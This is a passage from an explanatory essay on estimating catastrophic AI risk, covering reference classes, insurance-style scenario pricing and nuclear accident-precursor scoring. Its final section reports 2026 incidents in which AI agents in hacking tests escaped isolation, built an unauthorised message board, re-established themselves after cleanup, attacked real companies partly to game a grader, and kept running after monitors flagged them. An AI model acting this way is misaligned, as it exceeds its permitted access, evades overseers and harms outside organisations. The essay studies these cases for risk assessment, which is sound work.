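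They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also argue that an uncertain forecaster should report the high end of a range, because the logarithmic scoring rule sets an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens. This argument is weaker than the other two. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report the average, 0.505%, which is nearer the high end but is the correct probability given the forecaster's beliefs.

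### Replies to the argument

A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to pause. In the earlier example, a pause loses 1 unit of value, a catastrophe loses 1,000, and the pause halves the risk. On those figures, a pause is worthwhile if the annual risk is above 0.2%. A regulator who refuses to pause because the estimates are unreliable makes the same choice as one who is confident that the risk is below 0.2%.

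This shows that abstaining isn't neutral, but it doesn't supply the missing justification. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government should consider more than expected losses, and that it needs better reasons to impose a burdensome restriction than to leave people free. Whether that is right depends on how much worse it is for a state to restrict people wrongly than to fail to protect them, which no forecast can settle.

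A wide range of estimates can still guide a decision if all of it favours the same action. Samotsvety's estimates of 1% to 40% per decade correspond to about 0.1% to 5% a year. Nearly all of that range lies above 0.2% a year, the threshold for a pause that loses 1 unit, so it supports that pause. If the pause lost 5 units, the threshold would be 1% a year, which is well inside the range, and the estimates would not settle the decision.

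Forecasters who disagree about the risk sometimes agree about what to do. One sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study said "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among different dangers. But the argument for responding the same way across the range requires some confidence in its low end. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the low end is also a guess, and that the true risk might be one in a million.

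Ezra Karger, who co-wrote both studies, gives a more modest defence in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that if people are going to keep discussing existential risks, tracking forecasts over time is useful because it shows how beliefs about the risks and possible policies change. For that purpose, the numbers only need to be comparable from one survey to the next.

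In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative and said they expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and their new organisation plans to measure progress towards it. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. They favour a broad set of defences against AI risks, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. A government could justify much of that work without knowing whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

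In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. In doing so, they choose a reference class, though they don't take a base rate from it.

### Separating the people who write scenarios from those who price them

Another weakness of past cases is that the worst event on record is not the worst that could happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy from terrorism insurance. A US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time of day, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. No such attack had ever happened, but the detail gave the insurers a specific event to price.

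Carpenter and colleagues propose estimating the risk of AI catastrophes in repeated rounds. In each round, one team writes a detailed catastrophe scenario. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, then estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The organisers combine these estimates with data on real events, publish the result and commission the next scenario.

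Keeping the two groups independent makes sense because adding detail to a scenario can make it more convincing, even though each detail makes it less likely by requiring more things to go a particular way. A writer who has spent weeks on a plausible attack scenario is badly placed to judge its odds.

The paper's model divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of. For each risk, the expected annual loss is the frequency multiplied by the average damage. In an invented example, underwriters expect a certain kind of attack once in 200 years, with average damage of $400 billion, so the expected loss is $2 billion a year. An analyst who does not speculate about such attacks might still notice a quarter of this risk informally and estimate the loss at $0.5 billion, which is $1.5 billion too low. In the model, such analysts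 also underestimate how much losses could vary. Speculation helps most in the early rounds, and less if analysts would have thought of the scenarios anyway.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, and assumes that the underwriters' errors in estimating damage average out to zero. If the underwriters in the example had put the frequency five times too high, the true expected loss would be $0.4 billion, and the analyst who skipped the exercise would be closer to it. The paper argues that the process can also restrain excessive fear, but acknowledges that the estimates can't be checked without a real catastrophe. It does not estimate any AI risk itself.

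Scenarios can make it easier to choose a reference class, because they split an unprecedented event into steps, some of which have precedents. A forecast of a chemical attack planned with an AI model's help, for example, can use records of how often terrorists have tried to make such weapons and how often they failed. Scenarios help less with a loss of control over superintelligent AI, because the steps that matter most have no precedents.

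Forecasters also can't assign a probability to a scenario that nobody has described. Samotsvety's forecasters gave a 21% chance to a disaster outside their list killing a million people in a year, about the same as they gave a natural pandemic. This worried one of them, because probabilities are unreliable when the list of possibilities is incomplete.

### A procedure for forecasters

Forecasters cannot avoid choosing reference classes, but they can let readers see the choice and what depends on it.

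1. **Name the classes before looking up their rates.** The forecaster first fixes the threshold, the period and what counts as caused by AI, then lists several classes, including at least one that a critic would pick. Otherwise it is easy to settle on whichever class gives the expected answer.

2. **Explain what makes each class relevant and where the resemblance ends.** For industrial accidents, the explanation might be that companies and commercial pressure are involved in both cases, but that a factory stays in one place.

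3. **Report the full range.** If the report also gives an average, it should state the weights and the method. The choice of method alone moved Samotsvety's figure for AI from 10% to 17%.

4. **Say in advance what evidence would change the weights, and by how much.**

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster combines two reference classes to estimate the chance that AI causes mass deaths within ten years. If AI resembles earlier dangerous technologies, the chance is 5%. If it resembles the arrival of a more intelligent species, the chance is 40%. The forecaster gives the first class a weight of 90% and the second 10%, so the estimate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%.

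The forecaster then names a possible finding, such as a test next year in which an AI system copies itself, acquires resources and avoids shutdown. Suppose the finding has a 10% chance of appearing if the first class is right and a 40% chance if the second is. If it appears, the weight on the second class rises from 10% to 31% and the estimate rises to 16%. If it does not, the weight falls to 7% and the estimate falls to 7.4%.

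The forecaster gives the finding a 13% probability. Weighting the two possible results by their probabilities gives 0.13 × 16% + 0.87 × 7.4% = 8.5%, the same as the current estimate. Forecasters can use this calculation to check their planned revisions. If the revisions don't average out to the current estimate, the forecaster already expects to change it in a particular direction and should make that change now.

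## Scoring near misses: the method from nuclear power and other industries

A forecaster can score a system's own near misses instead of relying on base rates from other kinds of event. Each near miss gets a conditional catastrophe probability, which is the chance that it would have ended in catastrophe given what had already gone wrong. Ten near misses with a 1% chance each add up to 0.1 expected catastrophes, which is more informative than a count of zero.

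The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pioneered this method in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. In 1978 a review committee recommended that the NRC study precursors with the techniques from the first full risk assessment of commercial reactors (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). The NRC set up the programme in summer 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, in which a reactor lost feedwater, a relief valve stuck open and the core was severely damaged.

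The programme estimates the probability of core damage, which is one step short of catastrophe. The containment building around a US reactor normally has to fail as well before much radioactive material escapes. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2022) uses the rule of thumb that containment fails in one in ten cases of core damage.

### From an event report to a score

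The process begins with compulsory reports. US law requires nuclear plants to report any departure from their licence conditions and any failure or weakening of a safety function. NRC inspectors work permanently at every plant and the penalties for concealment are severe, so Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute".

Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory then screen the reports for events such as a loss of outside electricity or the failure of part of an emergency cooling system. This first screening removes about 85% of reports, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

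Analysts place each remaining event on an event tree, a diagram that starts with an initial fault and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. Every path through the tree is one way the event could unfold. The programme's first trees covered four initial faults: a loss of main feedwater (the water that carries heat away from the reactor), a loss of outside electricity, a small coolant leak and a broken steam line.

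To score the event, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in core damage. For a safeguard that failed during the event, *An interpretation of accident precursor data* uses the probability that operators would not have restored it in time, and for every other safeguard it uses the ordinary failure probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor loses its main feedwater and the backup pumps fail to start. Operators have a 70% chance of starting them in time. If the operators fail, an emergency system injects water into the reactor, but it fails 5% of the time.

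| Do operators restore the backup pumps? | Does emergency injection work? | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (70%) | Not needed | Core safe | 70% |
| No (30%) | Yes (95%) | Core safe | 28.5% |
| No (30%) | No (5%) | Core damage | 1.5% |

The score is 1.5%. If the backup pumps had started normally, the analyst would have used their ordinary failure probability instead. If that probability were 1 in 1,000, the score would have been 1 in 20,000, which is 300 times lower.

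Many precursors involve a broken safeguard that no emergency happened to test. An inspector might find that the backup pumps had been out of order for 30 days, during which the main feedwater never failed. The analyst then also multiplies by the chance that an emergency would have arrived in that time. If a reactor loses its main feedwater once every two years on average, the chance in 30 days is about 4%, so the score is 4% × 1.5%, or about 0.06%. (Strictly, the NRC counts only the increase over the reactor's normal risk, but here the difference is negligible.)

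How long an outage lasts therefore matters a great deal. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes how an operator at the Watts Bar plant closed the wrong valve while the parallel cooling system was out for maintenance. The reactor had neither system for four minutes, and inspectors rated the event of very low safety significance. An emergency that occurs once every two years has only about a 1 in 260,000 chance of starting in any four-minute period.

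The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page gives the threshold for a precursor as one in a million, for an "important" precursor as 1 in 10,000 and for a "significant" one as 1 in 1,000. When an event begins with an emergency, the threshold for a precursor can be higher at some plants. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 scored 6 in a million but did not count as a precursor, because that plant's threshold is 18 in a million. A loss of outside power at South Texas scored 4 in a million and did count. The number of precursors therefore depends partly on which plants had the events, as well as on how dangerous the events were.

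The last step is to add up the scores and divide by exposure:

rate of core damage ≈ sum of scores ÷ reactor-years

A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. If the scores from 200 reactor-years add up to 0.1, the estimated rate is 1 in 2,000 reactor-years. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) explains that a conventional risk model adds up every accident an engineer can imagine, weighting each by how often its initial conditions should arise. The precursor method uses the conditions that did arise instead of those expected frequencies.

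### What the first studies found

*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, selected 529 for detailed review and identified 169 precursors. It classed 52 of these as significant, and about 38% of those involved human error. Sattison gives the resulting estimate as 2.3 × 10⁻³ severe core damage accidents per reactor-year, or about one every 430 reactor-years. The 1982 report gave a range from 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³.

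The US had roughly 40 reactors running on average over those eleven years, so the range implies 0.7 to 2 accidents with severe core damage, compared with the one that happened, at Three Mile Island.

The match is weak evidence for the method because the accident, Three Mile Island, is one of the 169 precursors. William Cottrell, who directed the centre that did the work, wrote in the preface to Minarick and Kukielka's report that the accident accounted for about half of the estimate. The other major contributors were a fire at Browns Ferry and a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco. Cottrell asked whether anyone could say if, in early 1979, such an accident should have been expected every 4 years or every 100. There is only one accident to judge by, so the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

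For 1980 and 1981, analysts found 58 precursors and estimated a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one case of severe core damage every 6,250 reactor-years. That is 14 times lower than the first estimate. Excluding Three Mile Island would halve the first estimate, but the fall would still be sevenfold. The number of precursors per year had nearly doubled, from 15 to 29, partly because more reactors were running. The improvement therefore came from the events being less serious. Sattison attributes it to more reliable systems, extra protective features and fewer linked failures.

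Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984) were more guarded in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. The foreword urges "great caution" because severe events were so rare, and describes the two years as a transitional period when plants were still making the changes ordered after the accident.

The later record provides a rough out-of-sample test. US reactors ran for about 4,000 reactor-years from 1980 to 2018, and none of the core-damage accidents that Wheatley and colleagues list for that period happened in the US. If the rate had stayed at 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, the chance of no accidents would have been about 1 in 10,000, so that rate clearly no longer applied. At 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, the chance was 53%. The record is therefore consistent with the lower rate, but it would also be consistent with a rate ten times lower still.

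By the rule of three, those 4,000 reactor-years give an upper bound of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴. Nearly four decades of accident counts therefore gave a bound almost five times as high as the figure analysts had estimated from two years of precursors.

Wheatley and colleagues made their own precursor estimates for the US and found that the rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They also checked conventional risk models against world experience. At a rate of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, which some models give, we would expect 0.15 core-damage accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. There were five, although three of them were part of the same disaster at Fukushima Daiichi.

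### How one event can dominate a year

The programme's reports for 1984 to 1986 gave no overall rate, but they sorted precursors into bands by score. Assigning each event the geometric midpoint of its band and adding these up still gives an approximate total for each year. The geometric midpoint is the square root of the product of the band's two limits, which is 3.2% for the band from 1% to 10%.

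| Score | Events in 1984 | Expected core damages (thousandths) | Events in 1985 | Expected core damages (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 31.62 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1 | 3.16 | 1 | 3.16 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 16 | 5.06 | 8 | 2.53 |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 8 | 0.25 | 14 | 0.44 |
| Below 0.001% | 23 | 0.03 | 39 | 0.05 |
| Total | 48 | 8.5 | 63 | 37.8 |

On these figures, 1985 was more than four times as dangerous as 1984, but one event accounted for 84% of the 1985 total. Without that event, the 1985 total would have been 6.2 thousandths, and the year would have looked safer than 1984. The 39 events in the bottom row barely affect the totals.

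The ratio between the years also depends on where in its band the top event fell. 1985 was about twice as dangerous as 1984 if that event scored 1%, and 12 times as dangerous if it scored 10%. An analyst who wants to know whether 1985 was a bad year should therefore spend most of their time on that event.

The programme still reports every year, most recently in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Hunter writes that screening left 24 of them for analysis, and that nine of those were precursors. The tenth precursor was a diesel generator failure that inspectors found separately. Six of the ten involved emergency diesel generators, but two of those six were the same generator failure at Susquehanna, counted once for each of the plant's two reactors.

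From 2015 to 2024 the programme identified 74 precursors, the lowest ten-year total in its history. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk.

### Why adding up the scores gives too high a rate

*The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (Johnson and Rasmuson, 1996) shows that the sum of the scores overestimates the rate of core damage. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of emergency happens 1,000 times and two independent safeguards each fail one time in ten. An accident requires both to fail, so we would expect 10 accidents.

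| What happened | Events | Score for each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first safeguard worked | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| The first failed and the second worked | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| Both failed, causing an accident | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 28 |

The sum is 28, nearly three times the true number. Each row estimates the same, or nearly the same, 10 accidents, so adding the rows counts the same risk three times. With more safeguards, the excess would be larger.

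The NRC's screening removes part of this excess by leaving out routine shutdowns in which all the safety equipment worked. Dropping the first row in the example would reduce the sum to 19. Wheatley and colleagues attribute another part to the score of 1 that the NRC gave Three Mile Island. The valve that stuck open there could have closed, so the same circumstances would not always have led to core damage.

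One remedy is to count the times safeguards worked as well as the times they failed, as Johnson and Rasmuson do in a Bayesian method. In the example, the first safeguard failed in 100 of 1,000 emergencies, and the second failed in 10 of the 100 that reached it. Multiplying the two fractions gives the correct rate of 1%, or 10 accidents per 1,000 emergencies.

But the fractions alone are unreliable when the record is short. With only 100 emergencies, the first safeguard would fail about 10 times, and there is a 35% chance that the second would work all 10 times, making the estimated rate zero. A Bayesian forecaster avoids this by starting with a prior for each safeguard, but the result again depends partly on the priors. The simple sum stays above zero as long as there are precursors to score, which is an advantage for rare events despite the sum's bias.

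Statisticians have proposed several other estimators, including Cooke–Goossens, Bier and Abramson. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* (1998) applied all three, along with the simple sum, to precursors from 1990 to 1993 to find out how much the sum's bias matters in practice. Such a comparison can show how much the estimators disagree, but not which is most accurate, because nobody knows the true rate.

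*The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) used simulation to test several of these estimators. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true accident rate, generates artificial records from it and checks how close each estimator comes. The results hold only for systems that fail in the way the simulation assumes, so an estimator that does well in simulation could still do badly on a system with hidden links between its safeguards.

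### Risks that the scores miss

Other errors push the estimate down. In 1990 the programme scored 28 precursors and set aside 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or lacked information. Those 53 add nothing to the sum, as if they carried no risk. Wheatley and colleagues also cite a finding that the NRC's models did not cover 30% of the non-negligible precursors from 2000 to 2010, and an event tree can only score the accidents it includes.

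Shared weaknesses can defeat redundant software, and they also make these scores too low. Suppose two pumps each fail one time in 100. If their failures were independent, both would fail together one time in 10,000. Ayoub and colleagues assume that between 2% and 20% of failures in such systems have a common cause. If these shared failures disable both pumps, the chance of losing both is 3 to 21 times as high as it would be if the pumps failed independently.

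The 2011 tsunami in Japan shows how much can depend on one surviving safeguard. It flooded both the Fukushima Daiichi plant and its neighbour, Fukushima Daini. Three reactors at Daiichi suffered core damage, but at Daini one of four outside power lines survived and the operators prevented such damage. A tree that treated each power line and generator as independent would have scored the danger at Daini far too low.

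These errors don't necessarily cancel the double counting. Cottrell and colleagues list potential sources of both overestimation and underestimation, and reviewers of the first study added more. Plant operators objected that the standard event trees ignored plant-specific features that would have made some events less serious. Other reviewers criticised the study for giving no uncertainty estimate and for mixing actual statistics with conditional probabilities.

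### Why the reports do not show a trend

Sattison warns against reading overall risk trends from the programme's reports, because its methods changed so much. The number of precursors scoring at least one in a million fell from 33 in 1987 to 5 in 1997, but this may partly reflect the changes in method rather than a dramatic improvement in safety.

The first studies used one set of event trees for each of the two US reactor types. Later ones divided the plants into classes, and from 1994 analysts used 75 plant-specific models. In 1988 a different NRC office took over the initial screening and applied criteria that were less focused on risk. From 1992 plant operators could review the analyses before publication, and analysts gave plants credit for backup equipment and procedures that the basic models had left out, which lowers the score for the same event. Precursors fell from 27 in 1992 to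 16 in 1993 and 9 in 1994 as these changes took effect, so we can't tell from the counts alone how much of the fall came from safer reactors and how much from more generous scoring.

Analysts could solve this by rescoring old events with the new models, as the NRC planned to do for its earliest data. It analysed the events of 1982 and 1983 only in the mid-1990s, using the methods of that time, so the results for those two years are not directly comparable with those for 1981 or 1984.

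The programme now tests for trends within the most recent decade. Hunter found no statistically significant trend from 2015 to 2024 in the number of precursors or in their total risk, and concludes that plant operators' risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective. The result for total risk is weak evidence, because two events account for 65% of the decade's risk. Any trend in the total therefore depends mainly on when those two happened, and a test could easily miss a real change.

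### Confidential reporting in aviation

US aviation depends on people volunteering information. Pilots who report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System gain limited immunity. The Federal Aviation Administration can still take action over an infraction, but it will not suspend the pilot's certificate. The system also removes the names of people and airlines, so nobody can use a report for discipline or in court.

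Tamuz found that this brings in reports of very different quality. Some pilots send a few terse lines, apparently just to protect themselves. Others describe in detail how the event could have become an accident, and some report dangers that involved no violation, so they gain no protection by reporting them. Only the detailed reports would give an analyst much to place on an event tree.

Pooling anonymous reports from the whole country can reveal a pattern that any one airline would see as an isolated event, but without airline names nobody can trace a problem to a particular company. American Airlines, its pilots' association and the regulator set up a separate scheme within the airline that can investigate reports and change procedures or training directly.

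Aviation contributes to scoring mainly by helping identify the steps that belong on an event tree. After an accident, analysts search the database for near accidents under similar conditions. The analysts are retired pilots and air traffic controllers who rely mostly on expertise rather than calculation.

### Nuclear-weapon close calls

Scoring is hardest when the remaining safeguards are human decisions. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly signalled that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one.

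An event tree for that night has at least two more branches: whether another officer would have reported a real attack, and whether Soviet leaders would then have launched missiles. Suppose one analyst puts the first probability at 10% and the second at 1%, while another chooses 50% and 20%. Their scores are 0.1% and 10%, a hundredfold difference, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

Engineers can settle a similar dispute about a pump because plants test their pumps regularly. Minarick and Kukielka estimated failure probabilities by comparing the number of recorded failures with the number of times each safety function had to work, including in tests. Nobody has such a record for officers and leaders who believed that a nuclear attack was under way. The officer's and leaders' decisions are also linked, because the leaders would base theirs partly on the officer's report.

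Even people at the centre of the same events disagree about how close they came to disaster. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than about 1 in 100. If a forecaster adds up scores for a list of nuclear close calls, the total will therefore depend mostly on who estimated the probabilities.

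### How people react to a near miss

A score is useful only if it affects what people do, and people tend to judge a near miss as a success. Dillon and Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* found this tendency among students and among NASA employees and contractors.

In a second set of studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that those who knew felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. This counts against the explanation that they were sensibly updating their estimates because a system that survives a scare may be sturdier than it seemed.

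An organisation could therefore calculate a worrying score, accept it and still behave as though the near miss had been good news. If near misses make operators bolder, a forecast rate based on past near misses will also be too low for the period that follows.

### What made the method work in nuclear power

The programme received reports of nearly all minor failures, because the law required plants to report them and on-site inspectors could check the reports. Few AI developers face similar requirements or inspections. Sattison notes that a precursor programme elsewhere would have to overcome companies' fear of repercussions and their wish to protect proprietary information, and give them a reason to take part.

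Engineers had also mapped the main routes to core damage before the programme began in 1979. The first full risk assessment came out in 1975. Sattison considers mature risk models essential because a precursor is usually a small piece of an accident sequence, and analysts need to know where it fits. A serious event that does not fit anywhere in the models is a useful warning that they may be incomplete.

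The individual probabilities came largely from data. Core damage was too rare to count, but pumps, valves and generators failed often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. The method estimates the probability of a very rare event from the rates of several more common ones, so it helps only if somebody can measure those rates.

The NRC also had the authority to act on what it learned, while the aviation system's analysts could only advise the regulator. The changes the NRC required after Three Mile Island lowered the risk that the programme was measuring, which made its original estimate outdated.

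Finally, the reactors had a lot in common. Ayoub and colleagues point out that although designs differ between countries and manufacturers, the physics is basically the same and every plant uses the same safety functions. Analysts could therefore pool experience from dozens of plants. A reactor built in the 1970s has to remove heat from its core in much the same way as a newer one, so a pump failure from decades ago can help analysts score one that happens today.

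## Applying near-miss scoring to the AI intrusions of 2026

Between July and September 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests. The reported harm was mostly stolen credentials and data, so none of the intrusions counts as a catastrophe. We could learn more by scoring them as near misses, but only if someone can estimate the chance that each one would have led to mass deaths.

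### What happened

The Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's tests of its own models' hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these tests ran with reduced safeguards in an environment that was meant to keep each agent offline and isolated from the others, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. The model's agents exchanged messages through a shared software service, exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, and attacked outside systems in addition to Hugging Face.

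OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An agent posted the first message on 12 May, and later that month an internal team saw both the messaging and forbidden internet access. In early July the agents caused an outage. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which unintentionally wiped the message board. The people leading the response did not know the board existed, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

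Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI started shutting the test down only after an internal security alert on 19 July. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models or datasets it hosts.

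OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the right answer, although early accounts described an attempt to steal the test answers. The agents had read online that the grader would also check how they found the answer, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for that reason. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents gained nothing. Three outside researchers also reported the central facts, describing a hack lasting several days that agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

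OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and added a fourth case, from January, in September. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text. Claude, Anthropic's model, was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

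| Claude model | What it did | Reported harm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Unauthorised access | Still under investigation |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs | Stolen credentials, access to several hundred rows of data, deleted records | No run stopped on recognising that the company was real |
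| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package in a public repository | 15 systems ran the package, and the model got into a security company's database | The repository's own defences removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access | The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

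These four cases share a cause, because the same outside partner built all the exercises and the same misconfiguration affected them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, with a different cause, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing it. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

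Meta and Google have confirmed cases too. Axios reports that Meta's models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies.

Anthropic's searches provide a measure of exposure, which AI incident records usually lack. Six of the 141,006 test runs in its first review led to an intrusion, or about 1 in 23,500. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found seven such runs and nothing else as serious, or about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower because the wider search included a great deal of work unrelated to hacking. Neither search gives the rate that would be most useful to a forecaster, which is the rate among runs in which Claude was trying to break into something and actually had internet access.

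### From an intrusion to a catastrophe

Scoring an intrusion requires a path from the intrusion to mass deaths. A simple version has four steps:

1. **The model persists.** It keeps its access, or a copy of itself, after the test should have ended.
2. **Nobody notices in time.**
3. **The model is capable of mass harm.**
4. **Recovery fails.** People cannot shut the model out or undo its work before the deaths occur.

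The 2026 cases provide some evidence about each step. In the three cases Anthropic first reported, its models never tried to copy themselves elsewhere, and all the runs ended after 10 to 34 hours of work. OpenAI's agents were harder to remove, and were back on the internet setting up a new message board on the day OpenAI finished rebuilding its software service.

Detection has been poor. Anthropic did not find the January intrusion until August, and the two victims it could reach from the other three cases had not noticed anything. Detection also has to lead to action. In another case that Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

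On capability, the Claude models mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, while OpenAI's agents found and combined previously unknown flaws. Both fall far short of the capability needed to kill large numbers of people. On recovery, OpenAI eventually contained its agents and quarantined the research model, but its first repair failed because the people who made it did not understand what they were dealing with.

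None of this yields a probability for any step. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each one could lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.3. The chance that an intrusion leads to catastrophe is the product of all four:

lowest: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸

highest: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 8 × 10⁻³

One intrusion therefore has between a 1 in 100 million and a 1 in 120 chance of ending in catastrophe. On the scale that US nuclear regulators use for core damage, an event at the bottom of this range would be too minor to count as a precursor, and one at the top would be a "significant" precursor. Ten such intrusions a year would add between a 1 in 10 million and about a 1 in 12 chance of catastrophe each year.

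Even if we take the middle of the range for each step, the score depends on how we calculate the middle. The arithmetic mean is 15.5%, which gives a score of about 1 in 1,700. The geometric mean is 5.5%, which gives about 1 in 110,000.

The tree is more useful for deciding what to investigate. If investigators could establish that the model had only a 1% chance of being capable of mass harm, the highest possible score would fall from 1 in 120 to 1 in 3,700. Establishing a 1% chance for any other step would have the same effect, so investigators can start with whichever step is easiest to assess. They should also consider how long each finding will remain true. A finding about a model's capability may not apply to the next model, while a finding that a company can cut off any agent within a minute might hold for longer.

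The choice of steps also affects the score. This tree has no step for motive, although killing people would not help a model whose only goal is a better test score. Adding a fifth step with the same probability range as the others would lower the top of the score's range to 1 in 410 and the bottom to 1 in 10 billion. An analyst can make almost any event look safe by dividing its path into enough steps and giving each a modest probability.

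Multiplying the average chances of each step also gives the wrong answer if one underlying factor affects several steps. A more capable model is probably better at persisting, at escaping notice and at resisting recovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten intrusions involve a weak model with a 2% chance at each step, and one in ten involves a strong model with a 50% chance. The average chance at each step is 6.8%, and multiplying four of these averages gives 1 in 47,000. But the strong model has a 1 in 16 chance of completing all four steps, and it accounts for one in ten intrusions, so the true average is about 1 in 160, almost 300 times higher.

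### One near miss or four

A forecaster can also set the tree aside and compare how well rival hypotheses about the overall risk predicted the number of near misses. Suppose a high-risk hypothesis implies a 5% chance of catastrophe and an average of four serious near misses each year, while a low-risk hypothesis implies a 0.1% chance and an average of one near miss. The forecaster gives the high-risk hypothesis a prior of 10%. These numbers are illustrative, and the surveys of forecasters would support a wide range of priors.

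Before the year begins, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 0.6%. If near misses follow a Poisson distribution, the likelihood ratio after n of them is

(e^(−4) × 4^n) ÷ (e^(−1) × 1^n) = 4^n × e^(−3)

With four near misses, the likelihood ratio is 256 × 0.0498, or 12.7. Multiplying the prior odds on high risk (1 to 9, or 0.111) by this ratio gives new odds of 1.42, or a probability of 59%. The yearly chance of catastrophe becomes 0.59 × 5% + 0.41 × 0.1%, or about 3%. Accounting for the absence of a catastrophe lowers this only to 2.9%.

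| Independent near misses in the year | Likelihood ratio | Probability of high risk | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 26% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 12.7 | 59% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 51 | 85% | 4.3% |

The estimate rises from 0.6% to 3% if Anthropic's four intrusions count as separate events, but falls to 0.2% if they count as one. A single near miss lowers the estimate because four were expected under the high-risk hypothesis. The choice of count changes the result about fifteenfold, and Bayes' rule does not determine which count to use.

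The four intrusions can be counted as one because a single misconfiguration made them all possible. Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended. A forecaster estimating how often companies lose control of their test environments should therefore count one lapse.

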